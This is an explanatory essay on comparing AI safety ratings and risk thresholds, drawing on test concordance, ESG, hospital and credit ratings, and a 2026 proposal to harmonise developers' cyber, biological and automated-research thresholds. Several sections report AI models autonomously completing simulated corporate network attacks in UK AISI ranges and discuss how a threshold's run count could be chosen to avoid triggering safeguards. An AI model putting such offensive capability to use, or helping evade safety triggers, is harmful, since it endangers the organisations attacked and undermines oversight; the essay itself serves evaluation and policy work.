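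A conversion is symmetric if converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score. Prediction is not symmetric, because it converted the model's score of 90 to 74, and then converted 74 back to 77 instead of 90.

Equity means that a test taker has no reason to prefer one test to the other. The developer whose model refuses 85% of requests would choose the 20-request test, but a developer whose model refuses 95% would choose the longer one, because the short test would fail that model about 8% of the time. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet rather than a requirement, and Moses describes all the conditions as aspirational, since real tests are unlikely to meet them perfectly.

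The last condition is that the conversion is the same in every population. The SAT and ACT don't meet this condition. Moses reports that the concordance between the ACT and an earlier form of the SAT differed between men and women and between ethnic groups. This was largely because maths made up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total. A concordance table based on all students would therefore underestimate the SAT scores of a group unusually strong in maths.

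Moses also lists a sixth requirement, that people take both tests under the same conditions, such as the same instructions and time limit. For an AI model, the conditions would include its tools, its instructions and any filter around it.

### Three pairs of AI scales

The table applies the five conditions to three pairs: OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's Critical thresholds for biological misuse; an OpenAI capability tier and an AI Safety Index grade; and Scale Labs' and Ubicloud's tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

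| Condition | Two biological thresholds | Capability tier and company grade | Two refusal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Partly: one concerns ability, the other expected harm | No: one concerns a model's abilities, the other a company's conduct | Largely |
| Equal reliability | Unknown | Unknown | Achievable with enough requests |
| Symmetry | No: a model could reach either level without the other | No | Yes, among models with the same filtering |
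| Equity | No: a borderline model might do better on one scale | No | No, while the testers count blocked requests differently |
| Same result in every population | Unknown, for lack of shared ratings | Unlikely | No: filters change the conversion |
| Mapping permitted | A comparison of wording | Prediction at most | Concordance, among similar models |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's biological thresholds don't match exactly, though their similar wording makes them look like the best candidates for translation. Google DeepMind's level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which are outside OpenAI's biological and chemical category. A model that gave dangerous help with a radiological weapon but little help with biology could reach Google DeepMind's Critical level without reaching OpenAI's High level.

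The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Concordance requires ratings of the same models on both scales, and each developer normally applies its scale only to its own models. Outside testers could rate models against both definitions, but they could tell which cut point was higher only if some models reached one level and not the other. For now, a reader can compare the definitions and judge that they describe roughly similar abilities, and attempts to harmonise developers' thresholds have to start from the same kind of judgement. That judgement is weaker than a concordance because nobody has checked it against results.

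A capability tier and a company grade measure different things, so they can't be equated, and a concordance between them would be pointless. A high tier might still predict a good grade to some extent, because the three companies with the best grades in the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also build some of the most capable models. But this pattern would apply only to the present group of companies, and it would fail if a careless company caught up in capability. Nor could a company use it to earn a better grade, since building a more dangerous model doesn't improve a company's conduct.

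The refusal tests come closest to a usable conversion, but Scale Labs counts harmful requests blocked by a filter in a model's favour, while Ubicloud leaves them out. If both used the same requests and reported a simple refusal rate, a model without a filter would get the same score on both. If a filter blocked 60% of the requests, a score of 50% under Ubicloud's rule would match 80% under Scale Labs' rule.

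If half the models on the market had such a filter and half had none, a single table might match 50% with 65%, which would be wrong by 15 points for both groups. Dorans and Holland devised a measure of this problem. It takes the difference between each group's conversion and the overall conversion, squares it, averages the squares in proportion to group size, takes the square root, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the measure would be 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, which is a very large error for a conversion table. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) collects such checks on five testing programmes, including the SAT and the entrance test for US law schools.

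The testers could avoid the problem by publishing how many requests the filter blocked, how many the model refused and how many it answered. Anyone could then recalculate either rate exactly. Without those counts, testers would need one concordance for filtered models and another for unfiltered ones. They would also have to keep updating both, because a concordance is reliable only for the models it was derived from, and developers release new models every few weeks.

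True equating has a narrower use in AI testing. A tester who suspects that questions have leaked into training data can write new ones to the same specification, run the same models on both sets, and adjust for any difference in difficulty. Scores on the old and new questions would then be comparable, unless the leak had already inflated the old scores.

### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings for much longer than AI buyers have. Several agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which includes carbon emissions and board independence. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014.

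The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged about 0.54. By Moses's formula, a correlation of 0.54 reduces the uncertainty about a second agency's rating by only 16%, and even 0.71 reduces it by only 30%. No pair comes near the recommended level for a concordance. A company in the top tenth on one agency's scale could be below average on another's.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, labour practices and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score, then used regression to estimate how much weight the agency gave to each category. The resulting formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the original ratings, depending on the agency. With these formulas, they could divide the disagreement into three parts.

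- Scope is the choice of what to include. One agency might count a company's lobbying while another ignores it.
- Measurement is how an agency assesses something that both include. It might judge labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- Weight is how much each category counts towards the total.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The agencies disagreed even about matters of public record. Their scores for whether a company's chairperson and chief executive were different people had a correlation of only 0.59. Two agencies' scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

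The exact split depends on the method. When Berg and colleagues used a different set of categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. When they used a regression to divide the disagreement, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight still contributed little in both checks, though users often argue about weights first because they are the easiest part of a rating to see.

The study also found a halo effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, and this explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who covers the whole company carries a general impression from one category to the next. Another is that some agencies won't give a good score for a question the company left unanswered, so a company that skips a questionnaire loses marks in many categories.

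Both could happen in AI ratings. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index may grade the same company in several domains, and four of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition didn't answer the survey. The institute could look for a halo effect in its reviewers' individual grades, but outsiders can't, because those grades are confidential.

### Splitting a disagreement between two AI raters

The same method works for AI ratings. Two hypothetical raters, Alder and Birch, each score the same chatbot out of 100. Both test whether it refuses requests about weapons and whether it cheats on tasks. Only Alder assesses privacy, and only Birch assesses child safety.

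| Category | Alder's weight | Alder's score | Points | Birch's weight | Birch's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing weapons requests | 50% | 90 | 45 | 30% | 70 | 21 |
| Not cheating on tasks | 30% | 80 | 24 | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Privacy | 20% | 50 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Child safety | – | – | – | 20% | 30 | 6 |
| Total | | | 79 | | | 57 |

Alder's total is 22 points higher than Birch's. The difference in scope accounts for 4 of those points, because Alder's privacy category contributes 10 points and Birch's child safety category contributes 6.

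The effect of measurement can be isolated by giving both raters the same weight for each shared category, here the average of their weights, which is 40% in both cases. Alder's scores are 20 points higher in both categories, so measurement accounts for 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 16 points. The remaining 2 points come from weight, since Alder gives more weight to the category in which the chatbot scores better. Measurement therefore makes up 73% of the gap, scope 18% and weight 9%. Berg and colleagues used the same logic, but they estimated the common weights statistically and calculated the shares from the variation across all 924 companies.

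If both raters publish their category scores, a user can remove the disagreement over scope and weight without their help. A bank that cares only about cheating can ignore the totals and compare the two cheating scores, 80 and 60. The remaining 20-point difference comes from measurement, and no choice of weights will remove it. The user has to find out whether, for example, Alder ran easier tasks or Birch used a stricter definition of cheating.

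A shared reference set would make such differences easier to trace. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes benchmark datasets for testing ESG agencies' methods. AI raters could likewise score the same few models, in the same configurations, and publish the results by category. If Birch scored every reference model about 20 points lower than Alder did, Birch would probably just be stricter, and adding about 20 points to its scores would correct for that. If the gap varied widely from model to model, the two raters would be measuring different things under the same name.

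### When disagreement is informative

A study of US hospital ratings shows what happens when users have to sort out such differences for themselves. Austin, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores*, compared ratings from U.S. News & World Report, HealthGrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports. No hospital was a top performer on all four. Of the 844 hospitals that were top performers on one system, only 10% were top performers on any other. Some hospitals even did well on one system and badly on another, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?*

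These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The Hospitalist reports that only 83 hospitals had ratings from all four systems. If each system had given top marks to one in five of them, about 17 would have had four top marks if the systems agreed perfectly, and only about 0.1 (83 × 0.2⁴) if the ratings were unrelated. A result of zero is therefore strong evidence against close agreement but weak evidence against a modest relationship. In addition, HealthGrades' list was called America's 100 Best Hospitals, so most of the 844 hospitals couldn't have been on it, however well the raters agreed.

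Some of the raters replied that their systems serve different purposes and that consumers can figure this out. According to NEJM Journal Watch, major teaching hospitals were overrepresented among U.S. News' top performers, while Consumer Reports appeared to favour small hospitals. A patient who needs a rare operation and one who wants to avoid an infection during routine surgery could reasonably choose different lists. Austin and colleagues accepted that different aims and measures largely explained the disagreement, but thought most people were unlikely to understand those differences. Leapfrog and Consumer Reports both called their ratings safety scores, so a patient could not have learned from the names why they differed.

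Disagreement between ratings is informative when raters say openly that they measure different things and users can tell which of those things matters to them. GPT-5.5 nearly meets these conditions, with a strong result on FAR.AI's leaderboard and a weaker one on F5's. A company that knows what each test covers can use the difference to decide where it needs extra protection. If both leaderboards had labeled their results only as a "safety score", the difference would have been confusing.

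Berg and colleagues regard differences in scope and weight between ratings as legitimate, because investors care about different things, but they see measurement differences as a problem if ratings should rest on facts anyone can check. Two AI raters may reasonably disagree about whether privacy belongs in a safety rating. But if one reports that a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, and the other reports 70% for the same chatbot in the same configuration, a user can't attribute the difference to the raters' priorities.

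Even measurement differences can be useful if the raters' errors are independent, because averaging then cancels some of them out. In a later article opposing the standardisation of ESG ratings, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the noisy scores still contain a real signal, especially about stock returns. Suppose four raters each make errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is only 5 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is about 8 points, and adding more raters could never bring it below 7. AI company ratings are likely to share errors, since the raters read many of the same public documents and the AI Safety Index takes some of its indicators from SaferAI. Averaging the Index with SaferAI's ratings would probably remove less error than a reader might expect from two separate organisations.

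## Attempts to translate developers' thresholds into common terms

A conversion table between OpenAI's levels and Google DeepMind's would require ratings of the same models on both scales, which nobody has. An alternative is to convert each company's threshold into a common unit, such as dollars of damage a year. In July 2026, Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues set out a method for doing this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

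They want developers to share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it, though each developer could still be stricter. They argue that without this shared minimum, a company that adopts a threshold that is weak or can't be checked puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, while all of them claim to have kept similar safety commitments. The companies partly agree. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, acknowledges that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

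Anterola and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks, automated AI research and biological weapons. They proposed a minimum for each of the first two, but found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

### Expected harm as a common unit

The method builds on two earlier papers. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and colleagues observed that companies had defined which models were too risky to release by what the models could do, rather than by how much risk they posed. A company could apply a risk limit directly, by comparing it with a model's estimated risk before release, or indirectly, by using it to work out how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues chose the indirect use and warn against using their figures to decide whether to release a model.

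The other paper, by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), gives a procedure for estimating the risk. Analysts define scenarios, build a model of each, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators that track the relevant ability, such as test scores. Finally, they estimate how much AI adds to the risk and combine the results.

For each type of attack, the calculation has three steps.

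- Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success
- Added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI
- Harm under a release condition = added harm × a multiplier for who can use the model

Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 10,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. After a developer releases a model to the public, attempts rise to 12,000 a year and the success rate rises to 6%, so the expected harm rises to $14.4 million. The model has added $4.4 million a year in expected harm.

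Public access has a multiplier of 1. If the developer let only vetted customers use the model, and this removed 98% of the exposure, the multiplier would be 0.02 and the added harm would be $88,000. If the developer published the model's weights, criminals could remove the safeguards and run as many copies as they liked. With a multiplier of 2 for this case, the added harm would be $8.8 million.

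This calculation connects the two kinds of threshold that developers use. A capability-based threshold, such as OpenAI's, mainly concerns the chance of success, while an outcome-based threshold, such as Google DeepMind's, concerns the calculation's final result. Anyone who accepts the other numbers in the calculation can work out what one kind of threshold implies for the other.

### A dollar estimate for cyberattacks

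Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of national systems. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a success rate of 10% and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion a year.

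They then estimate what a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They assume that phishing attempts would rise by 20% and that 12% of the new attempts would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. For attacks on large companies, they assume a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs as a test. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

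| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users is higher for more sophisticated attackers, because a hostile government can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can.

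Anterola and colleagues' reference point is $1 billion, the amount of property damage at which California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic. Only the last two release conditions are below it. To get down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9).

An auditor could check that target by measuring how often false identities get past the vetting, how often jailbreaks work and how well the company protects its weights. A company can currently call its access "trusted" without showing how many of the wrong people it keeps out. The paper doesn't establish that any existing programme meets the target.

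### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The authors chose most of the numbers themselves. They have no source for the multipliers, and they adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack until they added up to $500 billion. They acknowledge both problems and make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion in harm a year. If cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion, the added harm is still $13.6 billion.

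Their calculation also omits the model's benefit to existing attackers, which their formula includes, and counts only new attempts. In the fraud example, the same omission would lower the added harm from $4.4 million to $2.4 million, because it would count the 2,000 extra attempts but ignore the higher success rate of the original 10,000. If existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion rather than $19.2 billion. Existing criminals can use a public model too, so in this respect the estimate is probably too low.

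The comparison with SB 53 is weaker because the law's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year's crimes, most of them small. The $19.2 billion from phishing, for example, consists of 1.92 million thefts of $10,000 each. Only two of the ten types of attack have an average cost above $1 billion, and the paper's numbers imply that the model would cause one extra successful attack of either type about every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers average $500 million, so some could also exceed $1 billion. The paper uses $1 billion only as an order of magnitude and states that passing it doesn't mean any incident would meet the legal definition. The estimate is therefore evidence of widespread crime rather than of the kind of catastrophe the law describes.

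The estimate also assumes that AI gives defenders no help. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws too, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that companies must weigh these benefits when they manage cyber risk. Anterola and colleagues agree that the omission matters, especially because 73% of their total comes from phishing and other common crimes, where they think defensive AI is most mature. They calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from those crimes. If it cancelled all of that harm, the total would be $18.25 billion, still far above $1 billion.

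Nearly all of that remainder depends on the 60% success rate against large companies. The paper also estimates this rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gives only 8.4%, and it does not reconcile the two estimates. With the lower rate, the $18.25 billion falls to about $2.8 billion. If cybercrime without AI also costs only $100 billion, the total falls to about $0.55 billion, which is below the reference point.

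So the finding about public access holds under any one of these changes, but not under all three together. It is probably right, because all three would have to favour the developer at once to overturn it, and defenders are unlikely to succeed completely. But the margin of safety is much smaller than the headline figure of $67.9 billion suggests.

The method also treats the types of attack as separate, even though criminals often use stolen passwords to break into a company and then demand a ransom. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using a Bayesian network, which could represent such links. The network connects variables such as the quality of a phishing message and the chance that someone falls for it, so evidence about one changes the estimates for the others. It makes uncertainty explicit and is easy to update, but it needs a probability for every link, so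 it would still require better data.

### The proposed trigger

The common minimum is much simpler than the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed The Last Ones from start to finish within 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the test has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours.

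Anterola and colleagues chose The Last Ones using three criteria from Murray and colleagues: an indicator should leave room for models to score higher, independent groups should have confirmed it, and it should bear directly on the risk. They rejected a popular set of hacking puzzles because the best models already solved about 93% of them. The Last Ones met the criteria better, although no independent group had yet replicated the results.

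They set the cut point at any completion, rather than at a rate such as 5%, because no model released before 2026 had managed one. A change from none to some is harder to dispute than a chosen percentage. They fix the computing budget because models complete more steps when they can use more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at one budget might succeed at a larger one.

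A single lucky run can decide the result, which the rule was meant to prevent. The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the paper's method, one success always puts it above zero. For one completion in ten runs, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%.

The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a 2% chance of completing each run has an 18% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 64% chance in 50. The paper calls for testers to fix the number in advance but doesn't propose one. A developer that could choose the number and wanted to avoid the trigger would choose a small one.

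The trigger also does not match the dollar estimate. According to the paper's figures, a public model that never completed the test would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. A developer that took the $1 billion reference point literally would need to restrict access long before its model reached the trigger.

The authors say the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. This protects it from the objections above, but it also means they didn't derive the common minimum from the common unit. Expected harm is more useful for their other question, how far a company must restrict access to a capable model.

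They also propose two higher thresholds, one for models that discover new flaws by themselves and one for models that break into well-defended targets from start to finish. Outside testers could test models against all three thresholds, but no regulator yet has the power to enforce them as a shared minimum for companies.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show what a common minimum might change. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, added safeguards and started a programme for vetted users.

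Mythos Preview did better, with 6 of 10, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer had a cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that both models would have triggered stronger safeguards under their proposed rule.

The results are closer than they look. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10 runs. AISI attributes the later figure of 6 to a newer version of the model. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. Even 6 out of 10 against 2 out of 10 is weak evidence of a difference, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time.

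Anthropic also took precautions that its policy didn't require. It gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners working on defence, under Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). GPT-5.5, by contrast, was generally available by the end of April (Willison, 2026).

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |
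| Cyber threshold in the company's main policy | Yes, and the model reached High | None |
| Who could use the model | The public, with safeguards | Selected partners |
| Added harm per year, using the paper's assumptions | About $33 billion | About $0.3 billion |

The last row applies the paper's multipliers for public access with filters and for vetted users. By these figures, the company without a threshold chose a release that would do about a hundredth as much harm as the other company's. The multipliers are only the authors' guesses, but it is hard to dispute which release would do less harm.

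*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that Anthropic does have risk tiers for cyberattacks in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

The case for a common minimum therefore has to be that it would commit companies in advance, not that it would have changed what they did that month. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, and its main policy would not have stopped it from releasing Mythos Preview to everyone. OpenAI had promised in advance to apply safeguards at the High level, so outsiders could check whether it kept its word. A common minimum would have let them check Anthropic in the same way. It might not have made either release more cautious, because the proposal doesn't specify which safeguards companies should apply.

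### A harder test that models solved at once

In July, Anterola and colleagues described The Last Ones as unsaturated because the best models completed 22 of its 32 steps on average. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and it was building harder ones.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gave results for the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but not into this one.

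| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

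AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits. No security team was watching the network or responding, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, like that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that a model can move through a well-secured network than that it can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

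AISI nevertheless concludes that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. The way the models attacked the network closely matched one of OpenAI's criteria for that level. The results give outsiders a rare chance to check a developer's rating of its own model against a test the developer didn't run. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI also rated the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in November, but AISI did not include that model in its test.

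A model that can solve Zero Energy would almost certainly complete The Last Ones. The proposed minimum could still trigger safeguards, but it is now saturated, so it can't be used to anticipate the next jump in ability.

Zero Energy would probably work poorly as a measure for the highest of the three proposed thresholds, the one for well-defended targets, because results for OpenAI's models changed so much in one generation. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved none of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved every run it finished. A developer that waited for the first success would have had almost no time to prepare its safeguards. But AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the real change may have been more gradual.

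Time and cost can still separate models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 39% of GPT-6 Astra's, which matters to an attacker with a limited budget. Testers can also use a set of tasks at several levels of difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the top tier, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges. The set would have shown both the improvement and the room for more, though a common minimum would need other groups to reproduce the results.

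### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same calculation to biological weapons but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If any necessary stage is very difficult, the overall chance of success stays low no matter how much help the attacker gets with the others.

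Suppose a project has three necessary stages, with chances of success of 50%, 10% and 10%. The overall chance is 0.5%. Help that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise this only to 1%, while help that doubled the chances at each of the other two would raise it to 2%. Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If an attacker could complete a stage in either of two independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance for that stage would be 19%.

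A model can therefore score well on biology tests and still add little to the overall danger. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts, and they have saturated a set of questions about the planning stage. But the main obstacles so far have been practical skill and access to materials, and there is less evidence about whole projects.

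A RAND study published in 2024 found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without the AI of the time. In Anthropic's later trials, which scored participants' written protocols, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so all these differences could be noise.

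In cybersecurity, analysts can compare a model's predictions with millions of actual crimes. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for this, so estimates have to come from experts' judgements about events that haven't happened. Biology also has no equivalent of the cybersecurity test The Last Ones. Some biology tests are unsaturated and some have outside confirmation, but none has both and also covers an attack from beginning to end.

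The paper therefore describes what a minimum threshold would look like but does not set one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, giving a range for each estimate. Analysts would then simulate many combinations of those estimates. A model might meet the threshold if it doubled the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulations, provided that it helped at the practical stages that now hold attackers back. FAR.AI and SaferAI are working on the missing estimates in a project connected with the EU AI Act.

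The authors think the practical obstacles are weakening as AI tools take over more design and laboratory work, so a low estimate today could soon be out of date. They also think that similar wording across companies is a poor substitute for measurement, and Anthropic's experience supports them. In April 2026, shortly before revising its upper weapons threshold, Anthropic wrote that many models already met the threshold's literal wording.

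### A speed limit for automated AI research

Automated AI research doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm, so for this risk Anterola and colleagues measured the pace of progress instead of expected harm. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate, which Anterola and colleagues interpret as an average over a year. Google DeepMind's is a substantial acceleration, but it gives no number.

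If "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, it implies the same amount of extra progress as Anthropic's. OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal rate of progress, which over a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × 0.25, or one year's worth. Anthropic's is twice the normal rate for a year, which also adds one year's worth. The authors propose OpenAI's version as the common minimum.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Let C be a model's score on the index and t its release date. The rate of progress from an older model to a newer one is then:

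r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its earlier trend, measured over at least three months. The trend has to come from a fixed period. If it were continually updated, steady acceleration would raise it too, and a company might never cross the threshold.

They tried the rule on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year. The rate had therefore risen by a factor of 2.66, well short of five.

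The same figures look less reassuring against Anthropic's threshold, because a 2.66-fold speedup is more than a doubling. Over the 134 days, Anthropic gained about 0.6 years' worth of extra progress ((2.66 − 1) × 134 ÷ 365). At that pace, it would have gained a full extra year's worth in just over seven months. But the threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause, so these figures alone don't show that Anthropic was about to cross it. The estimate is also rough, because the authors read the scores off a chart and calculated each rate from only two models.

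The example reveals a weakness in the proposal. A company that doubled its pace for three years would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the common minimum. The authors chose the five-times rule, the less demanding of the two, so that every company could accept it. They could fix this by limiting total extra progress instead, for example to one year's worth over any period of up to a year. By their calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted that amount.

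The rule also can't distinguish progress due to AI from progress due to more chips or staff. The paper replies that faster progress increases other risks whatever its cause. A more practical difficulty is that the rule detects acceleration that happened before the new model was available to help with research. A company could also hide a jump by delaying the release, and auditors would need to see scores for unreleased models to prevent this.

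The measure should at least last longer than a single cyber test, because Epoch AI can add harder tests to the index as models saturate the old ones, and the rule depends on how quickly scores rise rather than on a particular score. However, whoever adds the new tests can affect the measured rate, so the index would need regular checks that its scale had not changed.

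## Credit ratings: a shared scale and the question of who pays

Anterola and colleagues had to guess most of the numbers in their estimate of AI's harm, but credit rating agencies have much better data. The three largest, Moody's, Fitch and Standard and Poor's (S&P), grade companies and governments by how likely they are to default on their debts. It is usually clear whether and when a borrower defaulted, so anyone with the records can count the defaults at each grade. Regulators use these counts to match the agencies' letter grades to one another, although each agency has its own methods.

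### Matching letters by counting defaults

A bank needs more capital to cover a loan to a risky company than a loan to a safe one, and EU law lets banks use agencies' grades to judge the risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1799* (2016) assigns each recognised agency's grades to six credit quality steps. In EBA's *Standardised Approach* (2006), an early version of the table from the European Banking Authority's site, a loan to a company at step 1 counted at 20% of its value when calculating required capital, and a loan to a company at step 5 counted at 150%, so it required 7.5 times as much capital as a step 1 loan of the same size.

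To place an agency's grade on the shared scale, the EU's financial supervisors take the companies that held that grade on a given 1 January or 1 July and count how many defaulted within three years. Defaults include bankruptcies, missed payments and deals that give lenders less than the original terms promised. If the agency withdrew a company's rating during that time, it counts as half a company, so that withdrawals don't make the grade look too safe. The supervisors then average the default rates of at least 20 of these half-yearly groups, over a period that includes a recession, and compare the result with a benchmark range.

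The table shows the ranges and the results from EBA's *Amended Draft Mapping of Moody’s Investors Service credit assessments* (2021) and its matching report on S&P (2021).

| Step | Benchmark: share defaulting within three years | Moody's grade | Moody's result | S&P grade | S&P result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.16% | Aaa, Aa | Too few ratings | AAA, AA | Too few ratings |
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.54% | A | 0.5% | A | 0.2% |
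| 3 | 0.55 to 2.39% | Baa | 0.7% | BBB | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.40 to 10.99% | Ba | 3.0% | BB | 3.4% |
| 5 | 11.00 to 26.49% | B | 11.5% | B | 12.9% |
| 6 | 26.50% or more | Caa and below | Not listed | CCC and below | Not listed |

On 1 January 2008, 350.5 companies held Moody's Ba grade, counting withdrawn ratings as half, and 28 of them (8.0%) defaulted within three years. Of the 332 companies rated Ba on 1 January 2010, only two (0.6%) did. The long-run average was 3.0%, which belongs to step 4. The 2010 group alone would have put Ba at step 3, so a rater with data from only a few years with few defaults can easily look too good. The supervisors also compare each group's default rate with a warning level, 11% for step 4, to catch an agency whose standards are slipping. The 2008 group had Ba's highest default rate, and it was still below that level.

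This method ties each scale to outcomes, so unlike a concordance, it doesn't need ratings of the same companies on both scales. It also makes the labels unimportant. A B1 from Moody's is at step 5, a B1 from the smaller agency modeFinance is at step 3, and the Banque de France's 3++ is at step 1.

The match is rough, however. An A from Moody's and an A from S&P are both at step 2, but companies with the Moody's rating defaulted about two and a half times as often. The regulation describes the steps as a tool for setting banks' capital requirements, and a separate exercise is meant to help investors compare ratings.

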